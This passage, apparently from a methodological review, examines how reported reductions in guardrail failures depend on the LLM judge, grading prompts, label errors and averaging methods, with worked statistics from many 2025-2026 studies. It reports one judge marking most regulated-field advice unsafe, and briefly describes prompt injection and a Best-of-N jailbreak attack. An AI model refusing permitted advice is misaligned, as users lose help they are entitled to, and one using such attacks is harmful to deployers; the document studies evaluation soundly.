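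The measured reduction also depends on which model grades the answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tests a prompt intended to stop medical chatbots from giving overconfident answers. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano graded them and by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 did. In a larger set of 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Claude rated safe, while Claude rated only 15 unsafe that GPT-5.4-nano rated safe. The prompt reduced unsafe answers under both graders, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

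#### Prompts and policies

Changing only the grader's prompt can reverse a comparison. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that all defined harm in the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Zhang's published rates can also be used to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GLM-5, though Claude was grading its own answers. With a prompt that had the grader check each claim separately, Claude's rate of harmful answers was 42% lower than GLM-5's (4.8% against 8.3%). With a prompt that asked for one overall verdict, Claude's rate was 12% higher (16.8% against 15.0%).

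Most of this instability came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test. The average harmful rate for those requests varied by 39.6 points between grading prompts, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Grading may therefore be much more consistent for a guardrail that targets a clearly defined harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was the most accurate.

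Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy instead, and three people confirmed that the rewrites kept its meaning. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occur when a judge repeats the same task. Two identical runs of GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 6.8% of cases, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Identical runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the study, disagreed on 6.3%, but the rewrites added nothing to that.

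Real changes in strictness had far larger effects. When Weng and colleagues replaced wording such as "any violation" with "clear and significant violations", the judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The study deliberately included many cases where strict and lenient human labels differ, so the effect on ordinary data would probably be smaller. Still, a guardrail's maker usually writes the reference judge's prompt, and the judge would make extra errors if that prompt's policy were even slightly more lenient or stricter than the test labels.

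A clear policy doesn't always solve the problem, because a judge may not follow it. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), safety judges mostly keep to their own idea of what is unsafe even when given a custom policy that differs, such as one that declares alcohol unsafe. This seems to conflict with the strong response to strictness that Weng and colleagues found. Perhaps judges adjust how strict they are about familiar harms more readily than they accept new categories of harm. If so, a guardrail trained on a company's unusual rule would improve more on an LLM judge than one trained on a common rule, and the maker could not assume the same percentage reduction for both.

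#### Reasoning effort

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the study's pass-or-fail grades 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort and 84% at the highest. Changing that one setting cut disagreements from 28% to 16%, a 43% reduction. A new product that failed on 16% of these cases could claim the same 43% reduction against the low setting, but no improvement against the high one.

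The effect of reasoning on a judge's accuracy varies by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% at its default setting and again with about four times as much reasoning, which cost four times as much. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out, so a relative reduction measured against its total errors would be the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made small Qwen3 judges more accurate, and *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found less room for improvement as the models got larger. A comparison with an LLM judge is therefore hard to interpret if the guardrail's maker doesn't report the judge's reasoning setting, especially if the judge is small.

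#### Language

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had six inexpensive models judge whether an emotional-support counsellor had followed rules written in Korean and English. Switching the language changed 11% to 16% of verdicts, depending on how the rule was phrased. Rephrasing a rule within one language, for instance as a double negative, changed 11% to 15%. Given the Korean rule that the counsellor must not finish without summarising, Claude Haiku 4.5 once correctly identified that the counsellor had summarised but still marked the rule as violated. On short constructed dialogues with Korean rules, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed 3.8% of its verdicts when the phrasing changed, and GPT-5.4 nano changed 24.3%. Han and Kim used Claude to write the test materials, which may have helped the Claude models, and they turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting.

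A relative reduction also depends on the language of the material being judged. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), four judges chose the better of two answers, and all four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. A guardrail that was wrong 15% of the time in both languages would make 29% fewer errors than this judge in English and 45% fewer in Chinese.

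In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai had three chatbots answer 30 questions about seeking asylum, each asked in English and in Farsi. Three guardrails then checked the answers against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. Two of them, FlowJudge and Glider, scored answers on a five-point scale, and Mozilla.ai counted a discrepancy when the policy's language changed a score by two points or more. FlowJudge had at most two discrepancies among each chatbot's 60 answers, while Glider had 22 to 32. The third guardrail, GPT-5-nano, is a general model that gave only pass-or-fail verdicts. Averaged over three runs, its verdict changed with the policy's language on 6 to 13 of each chatbot's answers.

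FlowJudge's consistency isn't necessarily a sign of quality, because a guardrail that approves nearly everything will be consistent in any language. FlowJudge scored answers more generously than the human annotator in every comparison. GPT-5-nano's results also show how changing the policy's language could produce a large percentage reduction. It failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy but only 3 under the Farsi one. The annotator had passed all 30, so translating the policy into Farsi produced 73% fewer false alarms. The count fell only from 7 to 5 for Mistral Small's Farsi answers, and it rose from 2 to 4 for GPT-4o's. These are small numbers from one annotator, and they don't suggest that Farsi policies are better in general.

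#### Access to tools

Some of Mozilla.ai's asylum rules required facts that were not in the text, such as whether a law was still in force, so it built a judge that could search the web. In June 2026, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* described a demonstration in which 35 conference participants chose their own scenarios and compared the judge with and without tools. The two verdicts agreed 90% of the time. When the judge searched, it sometimes confirmed a claim and raised the score, and sometimes found an error that the judge without tools had missed.

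That 90% probably understates the effect of searching, because some judges hardly searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.1 tool calls per run, and GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2. Two judges described as having "web access" may therefore work very differently, so a maker would need to report both whether the reference judge had tools and how often it used them.

### Luna-2 and the claim of parity

A claim to match LLM judges depends on the reference as much as a claim to beat them. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) describes a product of the same name from Galileo AI, which sells evaluation tools. The product adds a lightweight trained component for each task to a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B in the main tests. It answers with a single word, such as "true" or "false", and its probability for that word serves as a confidence score. According to the paper, the product is at least as accurate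 as judges built on frontier LLMs.

The accuracy comparison includes only one such judge, GPT-4.1, which Goel and colleagues chose as OpenAI's best non-reasoning model. They prompted it to think step by step and averaged three runs per case. The paper includes Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its comparison of cost and speed but gives no accuracy scores for them.

The five tasks were detecting prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions), checking whether an answer is supported by its source documents, judging an AI agent's choice of tools, classifying tone and finding personal information. The table shows the published F1 scores. Its last two columns compare Luna-2's failure rate first with GPT-4.1's and then with the untrained Llama model's. The failure rate here is the shortfall from a perfect F1, as Hoover and colleagues calculated it for DynaGuard.

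| Task | GPT-4.1 | Untrained Llama | Luna-2 | Luna-2's shortfall against GPT-4.1 | Luna-2's shortfall against Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 100% more | 79% less |
| Support in documents | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 25% more | 91% less |
| Choice of tools | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 20% more | 86% less |
| Tone | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 20% less | 76% less |
| Personal information | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 8% less | 86% less |

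On prompt injection, Luna-2's shortfall is twice GPT-4.1's but 79% smaller than Llama's. "Parity" fairly describes most of the other rows, where the gap is one or two hundredths. The percentages in those rows are unreliable because the paper rounds F1 to two decimals. For support in documents, Luna-2's unrounded shortfall could be anywhere from equal to GPT-4.1's to 57% larger.

About 4,400 of that task's 5,000 test answers are supported by their documents. If F1 counts "supported" as the positive class, which the prompt's wording suggests but the paper doesn't state, a model that approved every answer would score about 0.94. Three of the seven base models that Goel and colleagues tried have a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what approving everything would produce. So the scores of 0.95 and 0.96 may be weak evidence of how well either system catches unsupported answers.

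Luna-2 may still be the better purchase. Goel and colleagues put its cost at $0.01 per 1,000 checks, compared with $3.60 for GPT-4.1, and it answers in about 150 milliseconds instead of three seconds. A company that could afford to check only a small sample of its traffic with GPT-4.1 could check all of it with Luna-2, and would probably catch more failures even if Luna-2 were slightly less accurate per check.

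## Who decides the right answer

Every failure rate so far measures how often a guardrail's decisions differ from the labels, and labels can be wrong. If a harmless message is labeled a violation, a guardrail that correctly allows it is scored as missing a violation.

Some labels come from human annotators, who read each case and apply a policy, and others come from language models. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained its guardrails partly on labels that several larger Qwen models chose by vote. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), these votes had an F1 above 0.9 on a sample that people had also labelled.

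Testers can also start from a written policy and generate cases to fit it. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help extract more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents. They then had language models with weak safety training write examples that break a given rule and similar examples that respect it. Each label records which kind of example the testers requested, so it is wrong whenever the model wrote the other kind.

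### Random label errors hide improvements

Suppose that a share *h* of the labels is wrong, and that the errors are random. A guardrail with a true error rate *e* then disagrees with the label in two situations: it is wrong and the label is right, or it is right and the label is wrong. (If both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they agree.) Adding the two gives:

observed error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*h* = *e*(1 − 2*h*) + *h*

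If 5% of labels are wrong, a guardrail that cuts the true error rate from 10% to 5% appears to cut it from 14% to 9.5%, a reduction of 32% instead of 50%. The table applies the formula to two true reductions of 50%.

| Share of labels wrong | True fall from 10% to 5% appears as | Apparent reduction | True fall from 2% to 1% appears as | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% to 5% | 50% | 2% to 1% | 50% |
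| 1% | 10.8% to 5.9% | 45% | 3.0% to 2.0% | 33% |
| 5% | 14% to 9.5% | 32% | 6.8% to 5.9% | 13% |
| 10% | 18% to 14% | 22% | 11.6% to 10.8% | 7% |

With 5% of labels wrong, an absolute reduction of 5 points still appears as 4.5 points. The relative reduction shrinks more because the label errors also inflate the reference's failure rate. This effect is largest when both systems already have low failure rates.

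Some real datasets contain wrong labels. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (*CourtGuard*, 2026) built a judge in which two language-model agents argue over whether a text breaks a policy and a third decides. They used it to audit existing safety benchmarks and found some label errors.

An audit of labels can favour the tool used to select the cases. If people review only the cases where the tool's output differs from the label, each label they flip turns one of the tool's failures into a success, while the same flip may raise or lower a rival tool's score. The reviewers will also miss any wrong label that matches the tool's output, so the true share of wrong labels could be higher than the audit finds.

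A review of every case in *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents at work, gave a much lower figure. Five reviewers from the benchmark's own team changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but they made 165 changes to the finer labels, which give the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the kind of harm. Even on the same cases, a failure rate for naming the exact problem may therefore depend on much less reliable labels than a failure rate for safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

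*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that read images, uses the same factor of 1 − 2*h* to argue that random label swaps can only shrink a gap between two scores. It adds that errors that depend on a model's score could enlarge the gap.

### When a guardrail shares the labels' mistakes

A guardrail can benefit from wrong test labels if its training labels came from the same procedure. In a hypothetical example, a language model labels 1,000 test cases and gets 50 wrong because it treats any mention of a competitor as a violation. A guardrail trained on that model's labels repeats those 50 mistakes and makes 50 others. An LLM judge also makes 100 mistakes, but none on the mislabelled cases. Scored against the test labels, the guardrail has 50 errors and the judge has 150.

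The guardrail and the judge are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. But measured against the labels, the guardrail has only 50 failures, because its other 50 mistakes match incorrect labels. The judge has 150, because 50 of its correct answers also count as failures where the label is wrong. The guardrail's maker could report 67% fewer failures than the judge for a product that is no more accurate.

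An observed error rate well below *h* can be a sign of this problem, because the formula above gives a rate of at least *h* when label errors are random, apart from chance variation. If 10% of the labels in a large test set are known to be wrong and a guardrail's outputs differ from only 3% of the labels, the guardrail must be repeating many of the labels' mistakes. Human test labels reduce this risk even when the training data are synthetic, as in *BARRED*.

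### Labels that follow different policies

Labels in two datasets can also conflict without either being wrong, because the datasets define violations differently. Kang and colleagues point out that a privacy violation means something different on social media than in a human resources department. In their tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity cases but 5.3% on cases based on the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 20.2% on messaging and zero on finance. These products were probably built for other categories of harm, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well they enforce their own policies.

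Even for familiar harms, some datasets are stricter than others. The Qwen guardrails address this with a third label, "controversial", for content that may be safe or unsafe depending on the policy. Users can choose a strict mode that treats such content as unsafe or a loose mode that treats it as safe. The table shows the F1 scores of the largest model, Qwen3Guard-8B, on three sets of prompts.

| Dataset | Strict mode | Loose mode | Change in shortfall from strict to loose |
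|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 45% less |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 40% less |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 179% more |

The same setting that nearly halves the shortfall on ToxicChat almost triples it on Aegis. The setting changes how well the model's policy matches each benchmark's labels, not the model's ability.

The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 over seven English prompt datasets, using the better of the strict and loose modes on each. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), which puts it behind the best rival in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, at 87.0. A customer who knows which mode fits their policy might reasonably use the higher figure, but the rivals' scores did not benefit from a choice of policy for each dataset.

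### GuardZoo's attempt at a common standard

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to put nine safety datasets under one set of categories. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 samples, including ordinary chatbot conversations, malicious prompts and records of AI agents. The largest source is Aegis 2.0, with 9,219 samples, and the smallest is R-Judge, with 632.

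Mo and colleagues first combined overlapping categories, such as one dataset's "violence and physical harm" with another's "violence, aiding and abetting", which left 19. They then merged some that often occurred together, including hate speech and discrimination, to reach 15.

The old labels didn't always fit the new categories, so every sample was relabelled. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each decided whether a sample was safe and, if not, which categories it violated. All three gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 samples (62%), and that answer became the label. Human annotators from a data service company labelled the other 12,327, using the category definitions and standard examples. The annotators had passed a qualifying exam, and their work was spot-checked daily. The final set is almost evenly split between safe and unsafe samples, and 35% of the unsafe ones violate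 more than one category.

The models disagreed on 38% of samples, but that figure overstates how often they disagreed about safety itself, because a difference over one category was enough to send a sample to a human. Mo and colleagues don't report how many of the original labels changed, or how any guardrail scored before and after the relabelling. GuardZoo therefore can't show how much of the difference between guardrails' published scores comes from the labels in their datasets.

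Guardrails can gain a lot from learning a benchmark's own standard. Mo and colleagues tested nine guardrails as released, then trained eight of them on part of GuardZoo and tested them on other samples from the same sources. Training raised the eight guardrails' accuracies from between 45% and 77% to between 87% and 89%. Qwen3Guard-4B made 58% fewer errors than Llama Guard 3 1B before training, but only 13% fewer after both had been trained. Much of the original gap therefore seems to reflect how closely each model's earlier training matched GuardZoo's labels and material. On two datasets kept out of training, the trained Qwen3Guard-4B was right 83% of the time, compared with 89% on the sources it had been trained on.

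Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but most of its labels are answers that language models agreed on unanimously, and the models can all be wrong. This procedure also makes some comparisons unfair. If a guardrail maker used GPT-5 Mini, one of the labeling models, as the reference judge on GuardZoo with the same prompt, the judge would by definition match the labels on the 20,133 unanimous samples, apart from any variation between runs.

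### How well LLM graders agree with people

When an LLM judge grades a system's answers, the judge's verdicts replace labels. Recent studies disagree sharply about how reliable those verdicts are.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge with native speakers on answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was between 0.81 and 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts. The speakers used the same policy and scoring guidelines as the judge, which probably increased agreement.

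Similar totals are weaker evidence of agreement. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150. The totals don't show whether these were the same answers, so the two could have disagreed on as few as 14 answers or on many more.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, on answers to jailbreak attempts. The study drew on 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. One judge was right on only 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests.

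The cases were deliberately hard, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The annotators also counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, and some of the judges may follow a narrower policy. The result is a poor estimate of a judge's accuracy on all answers, but it is relevant to attack success rates, because those count exactly the answers that a judge flags. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

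Agreement between judges also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute) used six models to judge answers written by GPT-4o Mini. On English answers about violence and similar harms, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.60. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Most judges called nearly everything safe, so they often agreed without identifying the same problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, giving the reason that a language model shouldn't offer such advice. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

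*ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a defence against attacks spread over several messages. It found only moderate correlation between LLM judges and reports its results under more than one. Comparing these results shows whether an improvement depends on the choice of judge, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the grader's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as graders.

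The grader's sensitivity is its recall on real failures, and its specificity is one minus its false alarm rate. The observed failure rate mixes real failures with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% checks 2,000 answers from a chatbot without a guardrail and 2,000 with one. It marks 270 failures (13.5%) in the first set and 185 (9.25%) in the second, a reduction of 31%. The corrected rates are:

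- without the guardrail: (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%
- with the guardrail: (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%

The guardrail has really cut failures by 50%.

Both corrected rates have the same denominator, so it cancels out of the relative reduction. The result depends only on the two observed rates and the grader's false alarm rate, *f*:

corrected relative reduction = (13.5% − 9.25%) / (13.5% − *f*)

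The correction therefore needs an accurate value of *f*. If people checked 100 acceptable answers and found the grader had wrongly flagged five, its actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected reduction would be 37%, and at 9% it would be 94%.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty, and a rule for dividing the human labelling between the two kinds of answer. In this example, the rule gives a ratio of about 4.5 acceptable answers checked for every real failure. The grader must make mistakes at the same rates on the checked sample as on the test data, which may not hold if the sample is easier. The share of failures can differ between the two.

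The correction can leave wide margins of error. Lee and colleagues tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used a tenth of the human votes to measure the judge's errors. The correction reduced the bias for all six models tested, but the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed on this benchmark was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based directly on the same number of human votes.

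### Whether a biased grader can still rank systems

A guardrail maker could reply that the exact rates don't matter if the same grader scores both systems, since its bias affects them equally. This is correct under a condition that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out. The grader must have the same sensitivity and the same specificity on both systems' answers. Then:

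observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

As long as the grader is better than chance, the factor in brackets is positive and the better system ranks higher. In the worked example, the factor is 0.85, so a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.25 points. The ranking is still correct, but the reported reduction would be 31% instead of 50%.

Fiedler also shows what can happen when the condition fails. Two LLM judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Applying one shared correction to both models widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. A method that used human labels for each model's own answers ranked the models correctly but exaggerated Gemma's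 lead.

Safety graders can fail in the same way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes an attack called Best-of-N, which makes many slightly altered attempts and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. With enough attempts, the grader is likely to mark some harmless answer as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

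Adding a guardrail to a chatbot may change how often the grader mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one. A blocked request usually produces a short standard refusal, which a grader can easily recognise as harmless. Without the guardrail, the chatbot gives more long answers on sensitive subjects, where false alarms are more likely. The grader would then raise fewer false alarms on the guarded system, exaggerating the guardrail's benefit.

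Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, with confidence intervals. Even these measurements may not show which of two closely matched systems is better. On maths questions, Gemma was 0.3 points ahead of the other model, and the measurements showed no clear difference in how accurately the judges graded the two. The judges still put Gemma 4.6 and 3.8 points behind.

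## Averaging across different tasks

Guardrail makers often test a product on several tasks and then advertise a single percentage reduction in failures. The reduction usually differs from task to task. Several ways of averaging the results are reasonable, and the choice between them can change which of two guardrails looks better.

### Four summaries of one table

In this invented example, a company tests guardrails A and B on two tasks: spotting threats in customers' messages, and spotting replies in which the company's chatbot promises a refund it shouldn't.

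| | Error rate on threats (1,000 cases) | Error rate on refunds (200 cases) | Mean error rate | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 50 |
| B | 2% | 10% | 6% | 40 |

B's error rate is twice A's on threats but half of A's on refunds. With A as the reference, the company could summarise this in four ways:

- The mean of per-task reductions averages −100% for threats (a doubling) and 50% for refunds. The result is −25%, or 25% more failures for B.
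- The reduction in mean error averages the error rates first. The mean falls from 10.5% to 6%, so B has 43% fewer failures.
- The reduction in pooled errors counts the errors in all 1,200 cases. They fall from 50 to 40, so B has 20% fewer failures.
- The geometric mean of ratios multiplies B's two error ratios, 2 and 0.5, and takes the square root (for *n* tasks, the *n*th root). The result is 1, so the guardrails are equal.

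The next table adds the same comparisons with B as the reference.

| Summary | B's failures compared with A's | A's failures compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of per-task reductions | 25% more | 25% more |
| Reduction in mean error | 43% fewer | 75% more |
| Reduction in pooled errors | 20% fewer | 25% more |
| Geometric mean of ratios | Equal | Equal |

If one guardrail has half the failure rate of another on one task and double on a second, the mean of per-task reductions gives whichever guardrail is being compared with the reference a 25% higher failure rate. This is because halving a rate counts as a 50% reduction, while doubling it counts as a 100% increase. The method therefore tends to favour the reference system, and it never gives a larger reduction than the geometric mean does.

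The reduction in mean error doesn't contradict itself in this way, but it gives the tasks very unequal influence. It is a weighted average of the per-task reductions, and each task's weight is the reference's error rate on it:

reduction in mean error = (1 × (−100%) + 20 × 50%) / (1 + 20) = 43%

Refunds count 20 times as much as threats because A fails 20 times as often on them. If A were an LLM judge and a worse prompt raised its error rate on refunds to 40%, B's reduction in mean error would rise from 43% to 71%, because the worse prompt would increase both B's reduction on refunds and the weight refunds get.

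### Ratios and totals

Computer engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s, when they compared machines by timing them on a set of programs. They commonly divided each time by a reference machine's time and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the ordinary mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

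Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that although the geometric mean gives the same answer whichever machine is the reference, that answer is "consistently wrong". Smith judges a machine by how long it takes to finish the work. In one example, taken from Fleming and Wallace's own article, processor X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. The programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Y's weighted mean time is 38, against 28 for X, so Y is slower. But Y's weighted geometric mean is 23.0, against 26.4 for X, which makes Y look faster. Smith advises adding up the times first and comparing the totals with a reference afterwards.

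Guardrail tests measure errors instead of time. A company that wants to know how many errors to expect needs a total, which the geometric mean doesn't provide. It estimates the factor by which two guardrails' error rates typically differ on a task. That factor may be more useful to a company whose own task is not in the test, since the company doesn't know how hard its task will be.

### Weighting by cases, tasks, traffic or harm

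A total also needs weights. If *a* and *b* are the reference's and the product's error rates on a task and *w* is the task's weight, then:

overall reduction = 1 − (sum of *w* × *b*) / (sum of *w* × *a*)

Pooling the test cases weights each task by its number of cases, while averaging the tasks' error rates weights every task equally. A company could instead weight each task by its share of the company's real traffic, or by that share multiplied by the harm a mistake on that task causes. The table applies these weights to guardrails A and B.

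| Weights | Threats : refunds | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,000 : 200 | 20% fewer errors |
| Tasks | 1 : 1 | 43% fewer errors |
| Traffic, if 95% of checks are for threats | 95 : 5 | 23% more errors |
| Traffic and harm, if a refund error costs ten times as much | 95 : 50 | 37% less harm |

A makes fewer errors than B when threats make up more than about 91% of the checks. The number of test cases is weak evidence of that share, because it usually depends on how much data the testers could find.

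Goehausen and Sousa report both pooled and per-dataset averages for their attack detector. At the strict threshold, its miss rate is 4.6% if they pool all the samples and 7.3% if they average the miss rates of the datasets. Another detector with a miss rate of 6% under both methods would have a rate 30% higher than theirs by the pooled average and 18% lower by the per-dataset average.

The gap probably comes from small datasets on which the detector performs badly. Its lowest F1 scores are 74.6% on ILION-bench, which has 400 samples, and 80.2% on BIPIA, which has 125. BIPIA makes up 1% of the pooled samples, but it is one of only 14 datasets that contain attacks, so it has about seven times as much weight in the average of miss rates as in the pool. The pooled weights are also fairly arbitrary. Half of the 16 datasets contribute exactly 1,000 samples, apparently because Goehausen and Sousa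 capped the number they took from each.

The paper opens with the example of an assistant that reads a user's email, where an attacker can hide instructions in a message. Attacks of this kind, called indirect prompt injection, come from three of the datasets (LLMail, ILION-bench and BIPIA) and make up 12.6% of the samples. The detector catches 96.9% of the attacks in LLMail. A company that runs such an assistant would learn more from the results on these three datasets than from either average.

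### A geometric mean of 19 scores

The largest recent comparison of guardrails, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), ranked 35 guardrails, including its own small model for Russian and English, on 44 datasets sorted into 19 groups. On a dataset with both violations and acceptable cases, a guardrail's score is the harmonic mean of its recall and the share of acceptable cases it passes. The harmonic mean of the dataset scores in a group gives the group score, and the geometric mean of the group scores gives the overall score. The paper's model came third with 0.743, behind larger models with 0.764 and 0.755.

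This is a geometric mean of scores, which can give a very different result from a geometric mean of error ratios. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the average as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the failures but barely changes the average.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, beats HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 12 of the 19 groups but ranks sixth. It falls behind mainly because of one multilingual group, RTP-LX, where it scores 0.108 and HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.326. Without RTP-LX, its geometric mean would be higher than HiveTraceGuard-Pro's, 0.807 to 0.778. One of the four parts of RTP-LX has only 26 acceptable cases, so a few verdicts there could noticeably affect the ranking.

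The table compares the two models in four ways, using the published group scores and treating the shortfall from a perfect score as the failure rate.

| Summary of the 19 groups | HiveTraceGuard-Pro's shortfall compared with Qwen3Guard's |
|---|---|
| Shortfall of the geometric mean score | 6% smaller |
| Mean shortfall | 13% larger |
| Geometric mean of the shortfall ratios | 56% larger |
| Mean of the shortfall ratios | 138% larger |

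The two summaries based on ratios depend heavily on groups where Qwen3Guard is nearly perfect. On SimpleSafetyTests, Qwen3Guard misses 1% of the harmful prompts and HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses 9%, a ratio of nine. The top-ranked model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, misses none, so using it as the reference would mean dividing by zero. A tester would then have to drop the group or add an arbitrary small number to every error rate.

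A plain mean of the scores would also change the ranking. Among the seven guardrails for which Oblakov and colleagues publish all 19 group scores, HiveTraceGuard-Pro would fall from third to sixth.

#### Groups that measure only recall

Seven of the 19 groups contain only attacks, so a guardrail's score on them is its recall. A guardrail that flagged everything would score 1 on those seven groups and 0 on the other twelve. The geometric mean handles this extreme case well by giving it 0 overall, whereas an arithmetic mean would give it 0.37. But a guardrail that is only somewhat too quick to flag still gains on the seven groups and loses points for false alarms only on the other twelve.

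HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags a lot, with a false alarm rate of 26.8% and a miss rate of 15.6% across all the data. Twenty-five of the guardrails have a lower false alarm rate, and only eight have a lower miss rate. But Qwen3Guard beats it on five of the seven attack-only groups, so those groups don't explain why HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks higher.

#### In-house data and training overlap

Oblakov and colleagues built three of the 19 groups themselves and used them while developing the model. One of the three consists largely of disguised versions of requests from another, for instance with the letters swapped for those of a different keyboard layout. On the 16 public groups alone, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scores 0.715 and ranks fifth, compared with third on all 19. Its lead over the fourth-placed model on all 19 is 0.001, which Oblakov and colleagues say is too small to be treated as stable.

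Some of the test data also appears in the model's training data, including at least 27% of the Russian prompt-injection attacks and 21% of the prompts from Aegis 2.0. The model caught 99.9% of the Russian attacks. That rate barely changed when the overlapping attacks were excluded, but Oblakov and colleagues advise against treating it as an independent estimate.

#### Two test harnesses

Even a model's score on a single task depends on the test harness, the code that feeds cases to the model, reads its verdicts and scores them. Oblakov and colleagues used one harness to compare the guardrails and another for internal tests. On the same 945 Russian replies, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 was 0.756 in the first and 0.671 in the second. Only 61 of the replies were harmful, so a net difference of 15 false alarms and one miss was enough to cause this gap. If failures are measured by how far F1 falls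 short of 1, the model has 26% fewer failures in the first harness than in the second. On the disguised requests, which included far more harmful cases, the two F1 scores differed by only 0.001.

### How the choice of tasks changes the average

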